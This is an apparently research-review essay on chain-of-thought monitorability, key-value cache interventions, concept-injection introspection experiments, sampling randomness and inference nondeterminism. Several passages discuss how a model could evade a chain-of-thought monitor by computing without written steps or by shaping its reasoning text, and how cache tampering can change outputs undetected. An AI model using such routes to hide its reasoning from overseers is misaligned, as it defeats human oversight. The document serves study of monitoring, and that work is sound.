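The more a model can compute without written steps, the less a reader learns from its chain of thought. Greenblatt's post on maths problems estimates how much Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, can compute this way. Without written reasoning, it solved half of the problems that would take a typical contestant in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, 3.5 minutes. The human solving time at which models succeed on half of the problems had been doubling about every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself guessed the human times. Greenblatt considers these guesses roughly reasonable but would like to replace them with measurements of real people.

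In November 2026, OpenAI published a broader study of how such abilities arise, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Pachocki and colleagues (2026) used two measures that they expected to be related to how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning. The first was how capable the model is without a chain of thought, because a model that doesn't need the text could escape a monitor. The second was controllability, or how well the model can control what it writes in its chain of thought, because a model could also escape a monitor by shaping the text.

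Different parts of development affected the two measures. Models did better without written reasoning if they had lower perplexity after pretraining, the initial training to predict large amounts of text. Perplexity is two to the power of the average penalty in bits per token, so a lower value means better predictions. Some changes to the architecture also improved performance without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability.

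If this holds up, the ability to compute without writing is partly a by-product of better language models, and developers can't avoid it just by leaving out a questionable training method. Pachocki and colleagues expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. They also rightly call both measures imperfect. Neither shows what a model does when it can write as much as it likes, and a model that could solve a problem without writing out the steps may still write them.

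Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that in some of the tests, models with more control over their written reasoning were no more successful at getting around a monitor, which weakens the link between the measures and actual evasion. It also mentions a commercial reason to rely on unwritten computation. According to earlier OpenAI research, a fairly small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a stronger model that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor, but its extra tokens take more time and computing power, which adds up for a company that handles millions of requests.

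## What changes when the cache is altered and the text is not

Transplanting a key-value cache from another run can change a model's answer even when the text stays the same. This is consistent with the proof that the tokens determine the cache, because a transplant tests whether the cache causally affects the answer, and the proof shows only that the cache adds nothing to what can be predicted from the tokens.

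### Prediction and causation

The text is sufficient for prediction if someone who has it, along with the weights, can predict the next token as well as someone who also has the cache. With $x$ for the processed tokens, $C$ for the cache and $Y$ for the next token, this means

$$P(Y \mid x, C) = P(Y \mid x)$$

which holds in every unaltered run, because $C$ is a function of $x$.

The text is causally sufficient if everything that influences the next token passes through the text. To test this, an experimenter keeps the text and sets the cache to some value $c'$ that the text would not have produced. Causal inference writes such an intervention as $\mathrm{do}(C = c')$, and for some $c'$ the result can be

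$$P(Y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(C = c')) \neq P(Y \mid x)$$

Records of ordinary runs, however many there are, can't separate the effect of the cache from that of the text. That would take runs with the same text and different caches, but in ordinary runs with fixed weights and exact arithmetic, the same text always produces the same cache.

Suppose a later position in the running-mean model must output the mean of the first two tokens, 7 and 5. The first-layer entries hold the 7 and the 5, and a second-layer entry holds their mean, 6. A model that reads the stored mean and a model that recomputes it from the first-layer entries give the same answer on every text. If an experimenter overwrites the stored 6 with an 8, the first model outputs 8 and the second still outputs 6.

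In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects. For a single decoding step with fixed weights, the graph is

$$\text{earlier tokens} \to \text{cache} \to \text{next token} \leftarrow \text{current token}$$

Earlier tokens affect the next token only through the cache, so overwriting the cache would probably change the output. It is an open question whether the entries that matter in a given case are the low-layer ones that amount to a copy of the words or the ones that hold results computed from them.

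A written chain of thought adds more routes. Let $Q$ be the question, $R$ the reasoning tokens, $A$ the answer, and $C_Q$ and $C_R$ the cache entries at the question and the reasoning:

$$Q \to C_Q \to R \to C_R \to A \qquad\quad C_Q \to C_R \qquad\quad C_Q \to A$$

Suppose a model computes an answer while processing the question, writes some plausible reasoning, and then retrieves that answer from the cache. The transcript determines every cache entry, so a predictor with the weights and unlimited compute could reconstruct the whole cache from it. Under greedy decoding, the question alone would be enough. But the answer passed from $C_Q$ to $A$ without going through the written reasoning, and the model might have given the same answer after writing something different. A transcript can therefore allow perfect prediction even if the reasoning in it did not cause the answer.

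### Editing the word, the cache, or both

An experimenter can change a word and rebuild the cache, change a word and keep the old cache, or keep the words and change the cache. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, tried all three on a small decision task. The prompt contains a rule, for example that an agent may cancel an order only if its status is "pending", and a field with the order's status. The model should cancel if the status is "pending" and refuse if it is "shipped". The table applies Li's results to this example.

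| Edit | Status in the text | Status behind the later cache entries | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the word and rebuild the cache | shipped | shipped | refuse |
| Change the word but keep the later entries | shipped | pending | cancel |
| Keep the word but replace the later entries | pending | shipped | refuse |

The decision follows the later cache entries each time, even when they conflict with the status in the text.

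Rebuilding the cache after an edit is the same as running the model on the new text, so the text is again sufficient for prediction. Keeping the old entries leaves a cache that no longer matches the text. *PatchKV* (2026) explains that an unchanged token after the edit can still depend on the replaced text. If the new wording is longer or shorter, later tokens also shift position. Software can rotate the stored keys to their new positions, but this doesn't update the content computed from the old wording.

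Li scored each result from 0 (the model acted on the old status) to 1 (it acted as it would after a full rebuild). Refreshing only the cache entries of the status field scored −0.028 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.005 on Gemma-2-9B and 0.137 on Mistral-7B. Li's summary that the field's own entries drive less than 1% of the decision therefore doesn't fit Mistral well. Recomputing everything after the field gave a score of 1.0, which was almost guaranteed because this is the same as rebuilding the cache.

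The most informative test kept the words and replaced the later entries with ones that belong to the opposite decision. The score was about 1, although the field and its cache entries still supported the original decision. In a related test, Li left the status alone and changed one word of the rule so that the decision flipped. Transplanting the later entries carried over the whole effect, while transplanting only the changed word's entries carried over almost none. The later entries therefore hold more than a copy of the status. A linear probe could read the decision from the internal states at those later positions, so the entries seem more likely to store the decision than a copy of the changed rule word, which the final position would then have to combine with the status.

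When Qwen3-8B wrote out a chain of thought, refreshing only the field's entries was enough for it to reach the new decision every time. Without a chain of thought, the refresh did not change its decision. Apparently the model rereads the field when it writes out its reasoning, and otherwise relies on the result it computed during prefill. Li says this depends strongly on the model. The paper is a single-author preprint from a company, Pine AI, and most of its evidence comes from templated decisions like this one.

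Changing the cache while keeping the text also has a use outside the laboratory. *Cache Engineering for Agents* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents modify their own active cache while their token history stays the same.

### From 17 to 15

*When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) describes an experiment in which a tiny change to a model's internal states still affected its output after a token of identical text. Asked for a number between 1 and 30, Qwen3-4B answered 17, which it writes as two tokens, "1" and "7". Huang and Liu then increased a single MLP activation at the last position before the answer. The model still wrote "1", and they removed the edit before it processed that digit, but the next digit was 5 instead of 7.

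When the model chose between 7 and 5, the text was the same in both runs and the intervention had ended, so the difference could only come from what the edit had left in the cache. Someone who rebuilt the cache from the weights and the text up to the "1" would have wrongly predicted a 7. Huang and Liu traced part of the influence by replacing selected cache entries. Replacing one attention head's output while the model processed the "1" was enough to bring back the 17.

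This case was chosen because the answer switched, which seems to be uncommon. On a new prompt, the same edit still shifted the odds between digits, but the answer remained 17. Only one of twelve new wordings qualified for the follow-up test, and the model still answered 17 on that one. Altering the cache can therefore affect the model without visibly changing its output.

### Asking a model about its altered cache

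Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked whether a model can report such a change. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, and nine concepts, including cats, bread, death and programming. To get a vector for cats, they compared the model's internal states on prompts that asked it to talk about cats with those on prompts that asked it to talk about anything. The experiment then had four steps:

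1. The model processes a fixed first exchange. The user's message explains that a researcher may inject "thoughts", and the model's scripted reply is just a pair of curly brackets. Meanwhile, the software adds the cat vector to the residual stream in layers 21 to 42.
2. The software stops adding the vector but keeps the cache.
3. The model processes a second message, which asks whether it detects an injected thought in its previous message, followed by the beginning of a reply, "The answer is".
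4. The researchers record the probability that the next token is "yes" and compare it with the probability in a run without the vector.

Because the model's first reply was scripted, the injection couldn't leave any trace in the text.

When the prompt contained only the explanation and the question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document on how information travels through the cache, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. In an earlier test with only the cat vector, vgel found in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* that a prompt giving the wrong location for the injection lowered the probability of "yes" from 53% to 22%.

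Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 prompts, the best of which reached 84.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In that prompt, they asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and padded the message with mock Latin. The researchers concede that the model could answer this question because the concept really was more active, without registering any tampering.

They also tested whether the internal states revealed which concept they had injected. The model got a shuffled, numbered list of the nine concepts and had to answer with a digit. Let $K$ be the injected concept and $\hat{K}$ the one read from the model. Each concept was equally likely, and nothing in the text depended on the choice, so

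$$H(K \mid x) = \log_2 9 \approx 3.17 \text{ bits}$$

A predictor with the text, the weights and unlimited computing time would still have all 3.17 bits of uncertainty. With the altered cache, the researchers recovered up to

$$I(K; \hat{K} \mid x) \approx 1.66 \text{ bits}$$

An earlier version of the study, which vgel and colleagues summarised online, reported 1.36 bits from 16 prompts. The prompt that produced the 1.66 bits led to the right answer 99.9% of the time for programming and 89% of the time for death, but never for cats or bread.

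This figure comes from applying the logit lens at layer 62. The signal drops sharply in the last two layers, so the model's output contains less of it. With the prompt that worked best for naming the concept, the model did no better than chance at telling whether there had been an injection. The concept can therefore persist in the cache even when the model can't reliably report an injection.

A simple bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the results. Random vectors of the same size raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points on average, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors. Answers to plain factual questions also hardly changed. But injection affected answers to questions that the model found confusing, such as whether snakes have eyelids, sometimes more than it affected answers to the question about injected thoughts. The document that helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B made Llama-3.3-70B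 claim to detect an injection in 97% of the runs that had none.

### Words put in the model's mouth

In an ordinary conversation, a model might consult its earlier internal states to judge whether it meant to say something. Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey tested this on several Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Each model had to say which word came to mind when it saw a sentence, but the experimenter wrote the answer for it, such as "bread" after an unrelated sentence. When the user asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say that, it typically said that the answer had been an accident.

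A model that disowns a word forced into its reply could be inferring from the text what it would have said, or retrieving its earlier prediction from the cache. To distinguish these, Lindsey repeated the test with a vector for the forced word, "bread", added to the internal states before that word appeared. Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest model in the study, then often accepted "bread" as its own choice and made up a reason for it. Adding the vector afterwards, while the model read the question about its intention, had no similar effect. The text was the same throughout, so the model's answer can't have depended on the words alone.

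This result doesn't prove that the model looked up an intention. The vector may have made the earlier context seem to be about bread, in which case a fresh estimate of what the model would have said would also have been "bread". Lindsey checked that the model could still repeat the sentence accurately, so the vector had not overwritten the text. But, as Lindsey notes, the model might have been reading any of a range of representations between the raw words and a finished intention. The vector had the most effect slightly past the middle of the network, which suggests that the model drew on something more processed than the words.

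In Lindsey's better-known result, Opus 4.1 detected and named injected concepts in about 20% of trials, with no false alarms in 100 control trials. This is weaker evidence about the cache because the software kept adding the concept's vector while the model answered, so the model could have been responding to the continuing interference at its current position.

### Noticing without recognising

An attempt to reproduce the detection result on Llama 3.1 405B failed. In 400 trials with two concepts, the model never gave a coherent reply that both reported an injection and correctly named the concept.

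Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on the same model and found that it did sometimes detect injections. Llama reported an injection in 31.7% of coherent replies when the vector was added at layer 30, but in only 4.3% when it was added at layer 70. It named the right concept in at most 12.9% of cases at any layer. The failed attempt injected only at layer 70 and above, counted a trial as a success only if the model also named the concept, and used weights rounded to 8 bits. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to.

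Even when models noticed an injection, they often named the wrong concept. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen3-235B's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but cannot tell what it is.

In one experiment on Qwen, the vector was added only until the end of the prompt, so anything the model detected while answering had to come from the cache. The model detected injections about as often as before. But when the injection was in the later layers, it mentioned the right concept much less often. This supports the view that the models detect the anomaly first and produce the concept later, while the vector is still influencing them.

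Lederman and Mahowald accept that an injected concept can persist in the cache, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found, but argue that this does not mean the model recognises it. Some of their controls also show how unreliable the model's reports of injected thoughts are. At one setting, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% of coherent replies it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that layer, it still reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims.

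Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) used a different control in *Can LLMs Introspect?* They told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, without altering its internal states. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this as an injected thought. Even when given a separate option for manipulation through the prompt, the models couldn't distinguish it from an injected thought. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may just be reacting to anything unusual.

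Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that text also changes a model's internal states, so a model that confuses the two may only be failing to identify where a change came from. This is a reasonable defence of their narrower claim. The cache entries a later position receives have no label showing whether words or an experimenter produced them. In training, words always produced them, so the model was never rewarded for telling the two sources apart.

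Post-training may also discourage models from reporting what they detect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), removing a direction associated with refusals from Gemma 3-27B raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%.

Critics of the claim that these models monitor their own states in any strong sense don't dispute that altered internal states influence later answers while the text stays the same. Singh and colleagues say the injection experiments meet their "privileged access" condition by design, meaning that the models' reports depend on internal states the input doesn't determine.

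### Remembering and recomputing in an ordinary run

Without an injection, nothing meets that condition, at least for an observer with the weights and enough computing time. Singh and colleagues found that even much weaker observers can do well. In the experiments they examined, models see examples of a label computed from their own internal states and then predict it for new inputs. In one case, the label measured how strongly the model held to a fact that the prompt contradicted. Gemma 3-27B predicted the correct level out of three 48% of the time. A linear probe that saw only the embeddings of two names from the prompt was correct 57% of the time.

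Suppose a model says "bread" of its own accord and the user asks whether it meant to. The model can look up its earlier prediction in the cache or work out again from the text what it would have said. Both methods give the same prediction if done correctly, because the text determined the stored one. Looking it up saves work, but no one can tell from a transcript which method the model used.

vgel and colleagues argue that a model able to detect injected concepts can presumably access its natural internal states too. But models never encounter injected vectors in training, and a strong vector may have effects that a natural state doesn't. Li's transplants are better evidence on this point, because the entries came from ordinary runs on slightly different prompts. They still created a combination of text and cache that would never occur naturally.

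Rebuilding the cache from the transcript removes any such mismatch. If Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had done this after the first exchange, the model would have answered exactly as in their runs without an injection. An auditor with the transcript and the weights can also detect tampering by comparing the stored cache with a rebuilt one. If the two differ by more than rounding can explain, something other than the text has affected the stored cache.

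## What random sampling adds, and where it is recorded

Two runs on the same prompt usually diverge after a few words, because the software picks each token at random from the model's distribution. In a standard transformer, these random picks affect the cache only through the tokens they select, because the random number itself never enters the network.

### From the draw to the token

Let $d_t$ be the next-token distribution at step $t$ and $u_t$ a random draw, a number between 0 and 1. Then

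$$d_t = h(x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) \qquad x_t = g(d_t, u_t) \qquad C_t = f(x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

The weights fix $h$ and $f$, and the sampling software fixes $g$. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) uses essentially the same model, in which every draw is independent of the prompt and of the other draws. A simple sampler lays the token probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the token whose interval contains $u_t$.

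The draw appears only in the middle equation, so it can affect the cache only by changing which token comes out. Writing $U$ for all the draws in a run and $x$ for the processed tokens, we get

$$I(C; U \mid x) \le H(C \mid x) = 0$$

Given the prompt and emitted tokens, the cache is independent of the random draws used in sampling. Two runs that emit the same tokens from the same prompt end up with the same cache, even if their random seeds differ.

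Suppose a model names its favourite colour and adds a punctuation mark. It gives "blue" a probability of 0.6 and "purple" 0.4. After "blue" it gives the full stop 0.9 and the exclamation mark 0.1, and after "purple" it gives each 0.5. The draws 0.31 and 0.72 produce "blue.", and so do 0.55 and 0.08. A token with probability $p$ adds $-\log_2 p$ bits:

| Answer | Probability | Bits from the colour | Bits from the mark | Total bits |
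|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue. | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| blue! | 0.06 | 0.74 | 3.32 | 4.06 |
| purple. | 0.20 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 2.32 |
| purple! | 0.20 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 2.32 |

The probability-weighted average of the total is 1.65 bits. This is the entropy of the answer given the prompt, and also the entropy the cache gains once the model has processed both tokens.

The random draws contain far more information than the tokens they select. If the software uses a 32-bit random number to choose the colour, "blue" shows only that the number was below 0.6, which is 0.74 bits. The other 31 or so bits are not recorded in the text or the cache.

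### The tokens that lost

The transcript "blue." doesn't show that "purple" had a 40% chance, but anyone with the weights can find this out by running the model on the prompt again. The text therefore determines the probabilities of the unchosen tokens, as it does the cache, without including either.

These probabilities can change how one reads a transcript. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave two open models factual records and asked questions about them, such as whether an equipment log with seven warnings contained more than five. Samplers often discard the least likely tokens before drawing, which made the false answer impossible in most cases. It remained possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma 4 26B and 31 of 480 for Qwen 3.6 27B, and in those cases about one in five sampled answers was false. Some of these false answers were sampled even though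 the model had given the true answer a higher probability. A reader of the transcript would take such an answer for an error or a lie, and only someone with the weights could tell that it came from random sampling.

### What the weights can't recover

The exact draw matters for questions about what would have happened under different conditions. Suppose a change to the prompt lowers the probability of "blue" from 0.6 to 0.3 and raises that of "purple" from 0.4 to 0.7. Whether a draw that produced "blue" would produce it again depends on how the sampler orders tokens on the line. If it always puts "blue" first, any draw below 0.3 still gives "blue", which covers half of the draws that gave it before. If it puts the most likely token first, "purple" now covers 0 to 0.7, so every draw that gave "blue" before now gives "purple". Both samplers produce "blue" 60% of the time before the change and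 30% after it, so no one could tell them apart from their output alone.

Chatzi and colleagues avoid the problem by specifying the sampler and saving the state of the random number generator at each step, so they can replay the same draws on an altered text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) instead works backwards from a finished text. It assumes a particular sampler, infers which random values could have produced the text, and samples from those, because the text doesn't determine the values exactly.

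The temperature is another setting that acts after the network has finished. With $z_i$ as the model's score for token $i$, the sampler uses

$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

If "blue" has a 60% chance at temperature 1, it has a 69% chance at 0.5 and 55% at 2, so a single "blue" is very weak evidence of which temperature the software used. A long text gives a better estimate, because high temperatures produce more unlikely tokens. Even one token that wasn't the most probable rules out greedy decoding, at least in exact arithmetic. The cache adds nothing to the estimate, since the same text leaves the same cache at every temperature.

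Nor does the cache record whether the model emitted a token at all. A user, a developer or an attacker can write words into the model's side of a conversation, and the model processes them exactly as it would process its own. An unlikely token is a reason for suspicion. How strong a reason depends on the probability $p$ that the model would have sampled it, the probability $q$ that someone inserting a token would have picked it, and how common insertions are:

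$$\frac{P(\text{inserted} \mid x_t)}{P(\text{sampled} \mid x_t)} = \frac{P(\text{inserted})}{P(\text{sampled})} \cdot \frac{q}{p}$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $q = 0.1$, the odds that the token was inserted rise a hundredfold. The probability of an insertion is then about 1% if one token in 10,000 is inserted, and 92% if one in ten is. Long answers also contain unlikely tokens that nobody inserted. If the tokens below 0.001 have a combined chance of 1% at each step, a 1,000-token answer will include about ten of them. A forger who inserts only likely words leaves almost no evidence. The auditor has proof only when the sampler could never have produced the token, and needs the sampler's settings to know that.

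Shkolnikov showed the problem by letting an outside random selector choose between the true and the false answer. The selector chose the false answer about 53% of the time, although the model favored the true one in most of the cases tested. The transcripts therefore contain falsehoods that the model had no part in selecting.

### Thinking of a number

A user asks a model to think of a number from 1 to 10, keep it secret and reply only "DONE". When the user later asks for the number, the model outputs 7. Had it chosen 7 at the start?

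All runs that have reached "DONE" have processed the same tokens, so their caches are identical. If the cache holds a choice of 7 in one run, it holds 7 in every run. Random sampling cannot have made the choice differ between these runs, because its only effect was to pick the word "DONE".

Now suppose that, once the model has processed the request to reveal the number, it gives these probabilities:

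| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

With the numbers in order along the line, a draw of 0.2 gives 6, a draw of 0.5 gives 7 and a draw of 0.95 gives 8. Three runs that were identical until the last draw have now revealed three different "secret" numbers. If $N$ is the revealed number and $x$ everything the model had processed by then,

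$$H(N \mid x, C) = H(N \mid x) \approx 1.67 \text{ bits}$$

All of that uncertainty comes from the final draw, so the revealed number can't have been fixed beforehand.

This doesn't rule out that the cache held a 7 all along and the model misreported it in 40% of runs. Shkolnikov has a control that makes this less plausible. Gemma and Qwen were told to secretly choose one of ten numbered options, and their later answers were spread across all ten. When the context stated that the secret choice was, say, number 8, they put about 99.9% of the probability on it. When the experimenter let the model sample a choice and placed it in the conversation history, later answers matched it in about 99% of cases. Evidently, these models can stick to a choice that exists as a token. The control isn't conclusive, because reading a number from the text may be easier than reporting one that exists only as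 an internal state. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that concepts they injected persisted in the cache even when the model's output didn't name them.

### Twenty questions and hangman

The argument predates these tests. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply it to a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to think of an object and the user has to guess it. If the user gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. They give no counts. They describe the possible objects as "in superposition", with each answer ruling some of them out. In a footnote, they concede that a hidden monologue, or a coded record in the visible dialogue, would let the model commit to one object.

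The LessWrong post *there is no one there* describes a test that changes the question instead of the random draw. Its author told models to pick a number between 1 and 100, then continued the same conversation in different ways at temperature zero. Mistral answered that its number was above fifty in one continuation and fifty or below in another, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave similar results. Rounding can make even greedy runs differ, but the author had checked that Mistral's output was repeatable. No single number fits both answers, so at least one of them wasn't a truthful report of a stored choice. The post also treats this as evidence against consciousness, a much bigger claim than the experiment can support, as several commenters pointed out.

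Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version on 17 models in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. The model "thought of" a number from 1 to 10, acknowledged this in a fixed sentence, and was then asked whether the number was 1, or 2, and so on, with 200 separate trials for each number. If the model has a number and answers honestly, the ten rates of "yes" should add up to 1. Seven models denied every number, so their sum was 0. One version of GPT-4o reached 1.085, which appears consistent with having a number and answering honestly.

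The test is too lenient to show that GPT-4o had stored a number. The acknowledgement was always the same, so every trial reached the question with the same cache. If that cache had stored a number, GPT-4o should have said yes to that number every time and never to the other nine. It said yes to 7 in 60.5% of trials, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. The sum of the "yes" rates also rose to 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3 and fell to 0.08 for 1 to 20, so the sum close to 1 for ten numbers looks like a coincidence.

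A second experiment in the paper is less convincing. GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. It contradicted itself in 86.5% of 200 games. Huang and colleagues blame the lack of a stored object. But the model still contradicted itself in 79% of games when they told it the object at every step, so most of the failures must come from bad comparisons.

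In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to secretly pick one of ten candidates at the start of a game. After each turn, they asked for the model's choice in a separate branch, so the question and answer never entered the main game. They set the temperature to 0 wherever the provider allowed it. GPT-4o's answer changed at 43% of turns when the candidates were numbers and 23% when they were named entities. They describe this as drift in the model's internal belief. Shkolnikov objects that the answer shows only what the model favours after processing the question. Shkolnikov reproduced similar drift in models that had no established choice, and it almost disappeared when a choice was stated in the context. On this reading, which seems right, the model had no earlier choice to drift from.

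In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model does make a choice and then loses the tokens. They had four open reasoning models host the game, with 50 games per condition. After four turns, they split each game into branches. In one branch they asked the model for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word from a list of five that fitted the board. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed in the first branch and no other.

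| What the model kept between turns | Games passed, by model |
|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2–12% |
| All of its private reasoning | 82–98% |
| A short private note, rewritten after each turn | 76–100% |

The notes were usually under 100 tokens, about a tenth the length of the full reasoning. Four existing memory systems did no better than the conversation alone, because they stored what the players had said, which never included the secret.

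Baldelli and colleagues also observed a commercial product, Gemini 3, changing its secret word. A summary of its reasoning on the first turn showed that it had picked GALAXY. When the user guessed the letter A, the next summary gave the word as JUNGLE, and the model replied that there was no A. The public conversation remained consistent. The model had emitted its original choice as reasoning tokens, but chat software commonly discards reasoning between turns.

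### A choice fixed by the wording

Baldelli and colleagues go further and claim to prove that no model relying only on the public conversation can host the game properly. If the conversation so far is consistent with two secret words, some guess will require a different reply for each. The model has the same distribution over replies whichever word is the secret, so it can't be right for both.

The proof assumes that either word could be the secret given the same conversation, so it doesn't apply to a model that always chooses "planet" after this opening prompt. Such a model can answer every guess correctly for "planet", even while other words remain possible from the player's point of view. The paper notes that greedy decoding with a fixed prompt would always lead to the same secret, and "planet" was the word GPT-OSS 120B chose most often. The argument does rule out a secret that differs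 between runs with identical transcripts.

The model could also use a less predictable rule, such as counting the letters in the user's request, taking the last digit of the count and adding 1. This gives a number from 1 to 10 that depends on the wording of the request, and a player who doesn't know the rule can't guess it. The number could also vary between runs if the model acknowledged the request in a freely worded sentence and based the rule on that sentence. A sentence with 10 bits of entropy has more than enough randomness for a choice among ten numbers, which requires 3.32 bits. The number would be fixed before anyone asked for it, even though it didn't appear in the transcript. If the model replies only "DONE", its reply can't provide this variation.

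One commenter on *there is no one there* says that a transformer could, in principle, easily pick and remember a number by computing it in early layers and retrieving it at later positions through attention. Another suspects that the difficulty is in choosing the number, not storing it, because token sampling is the network's only source of randomness. The spread in Shkolnikov's results shows that Gemma and Qwen weren't reliably following any such procedure, but training might teach a model to do so. Luo and colleagues partly succeeded by training Qwen2.5-14B to keep its later answers close to its first, which reduced changes from 37% to 14% of turns.

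A model with a reliable rule for choosing its number would reveal the same number in every branch of a game, whatever the final draw. Researchers would still need to edit the cache entries at "DONE" to determine whether the model had stored the number there or worked it out again when asked.

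## What rounding and batching add to the cache

The proof that the tokens determine the cache assumes exact arithmetic. Real chips round their results to a limited number of digits, so two runs over the same text can produce slightly different keys and values.

### Adding the same numbers in a different order

Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right, it gets 100.4 and rounds it to 100. The next two additions end the same way, so the result is 100. If the machine adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair gives 100 and the second gives 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101.

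In practice, a graphics processor (GPU) can add the same numbers in different orders. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a GPU might add up a row of four numbers. If the row is alone, two processing units add half each, and the chip then adds the two partial sums. If three more rows arrive at the same time, each unit takes whole rows and adds the numbers in each row from left to right. Servers process requests from many users together in a batch, so the batch size can change the order of addition and therefore how the chip rounds each user's results.

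The batch also affects which kernel the server uses. A kernel is a small GPU program for one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and two kernels that compute the same sum can round it differently. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that only measurement shows which kernels produce the same results. Two settings of one attention kernel produced different values for 31 of 32 log-probabilities, while 18 configurations of a kernel for another operation produced identical bits.

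The split between prefill and decoding can also change how attention groups its sums. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example in which attention processes tokens in blocks of 32. If 80 tokens are already cached and 48 are new, software that handles the two groups separately needs three blocks for the first and two for the second. If it processes all 128 tokens together, it needs only four.

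Thinking Machines Lab attributes variation in a language model's outputs to the other requests the server is processing. It rejects a common explanation, that a GPU's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits every time, and generating text normally involves no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. A server that got exactly the same set of requests again would give the same outputs, but users don't control the other requests, so the variation looks random to them.

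### The execution path as a second input

Let $e$ be the execution path, which includes the hardware, the kernels, the batch size at each step and the way the software divides the text between prefill and decoding. The real cache depends on both the tokens and this path:

$$C = f(x, e) \qquad H(C \mid x, e) = 0$$

The tokens alone no longer fix the cache, so $H(C \mid x)$ can exceed zero. Subtracting the second quantity, which is zero, shows what the extra bits are about:

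$$H(C \mid x) = H(C \mid x) - H(C \mid x, e) = I(C; e \mid x) \le H(e \mid x)$$

Any information the cache adds to the tokens is therefore about the execution path. Suppose a cached number is 101 when a request runs alone and 100 when it shares the server with three others, and each happens half the time. The cache then holds 1 bit that the text doesn't, indicating whether the server was busy. Rounding may change the last digits of millions of cached numbers, but two possible paths can't add more than 1 bit in total. Real servers have many more possible paths, because the batch can change at every step.

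Hardware can also leave a trace. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) scored texts generated on different setups and found small but consistent differences between types of GPU, which a classifier could exploit.

These extra bits aren't a record of reasoning. They can't add information about a result that the text already determines, such as the parity of 20 coin tosses. Rounding could still decide between two internal results that are almost exactly tied. In the game where the model thinks of a number, two runs that both replied "DONE" could then in principle hold different numbers. The cache would contain a choice that the tokens don't determine, but something like the server's load would have determined it.

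### One prompt, eighty answers

Thinking Machines Lab tested how much this matters by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long and generated with greedy decoding (temperature zero). The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens, which gave Feynman's birth date as May 11, 1918, and ended just before his birthplace. At the next token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". That split has an entropy of only 0.07 bits, and the entropy across all 80 different answers is at most 6.3 bits.

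A tiny error can send the text another way when two tokens have almost the same score. Suppose that "Queens" scores 20.50 and "New" 20.48, and no other token comes close. On a different execution path, rounding lowers the first score by 0.015 and raises the second by the same amount:

| Execution path | Score of "Queens" | Score of "New" | Probability of "Queens" | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
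| First | 20.500 | 20.480 | 50.50% | Queens |
| Second | 20.485 | 20.495 | 49.75% | New |

The probability has barely moved, but the greedy choice has changed. With sampling at temperature 1 and the same random draw on both paths, the choice would change only 0.75% of the time. If the scores had been 2 points apart, greedy decoding would have chosen the same token on both paths.

*MarginGate* (2026) describes a serving method that, when the gap between the highest scores for a token is below a threshold, checks the token by recomputing it in a fixed order. Other tokens are not checked.

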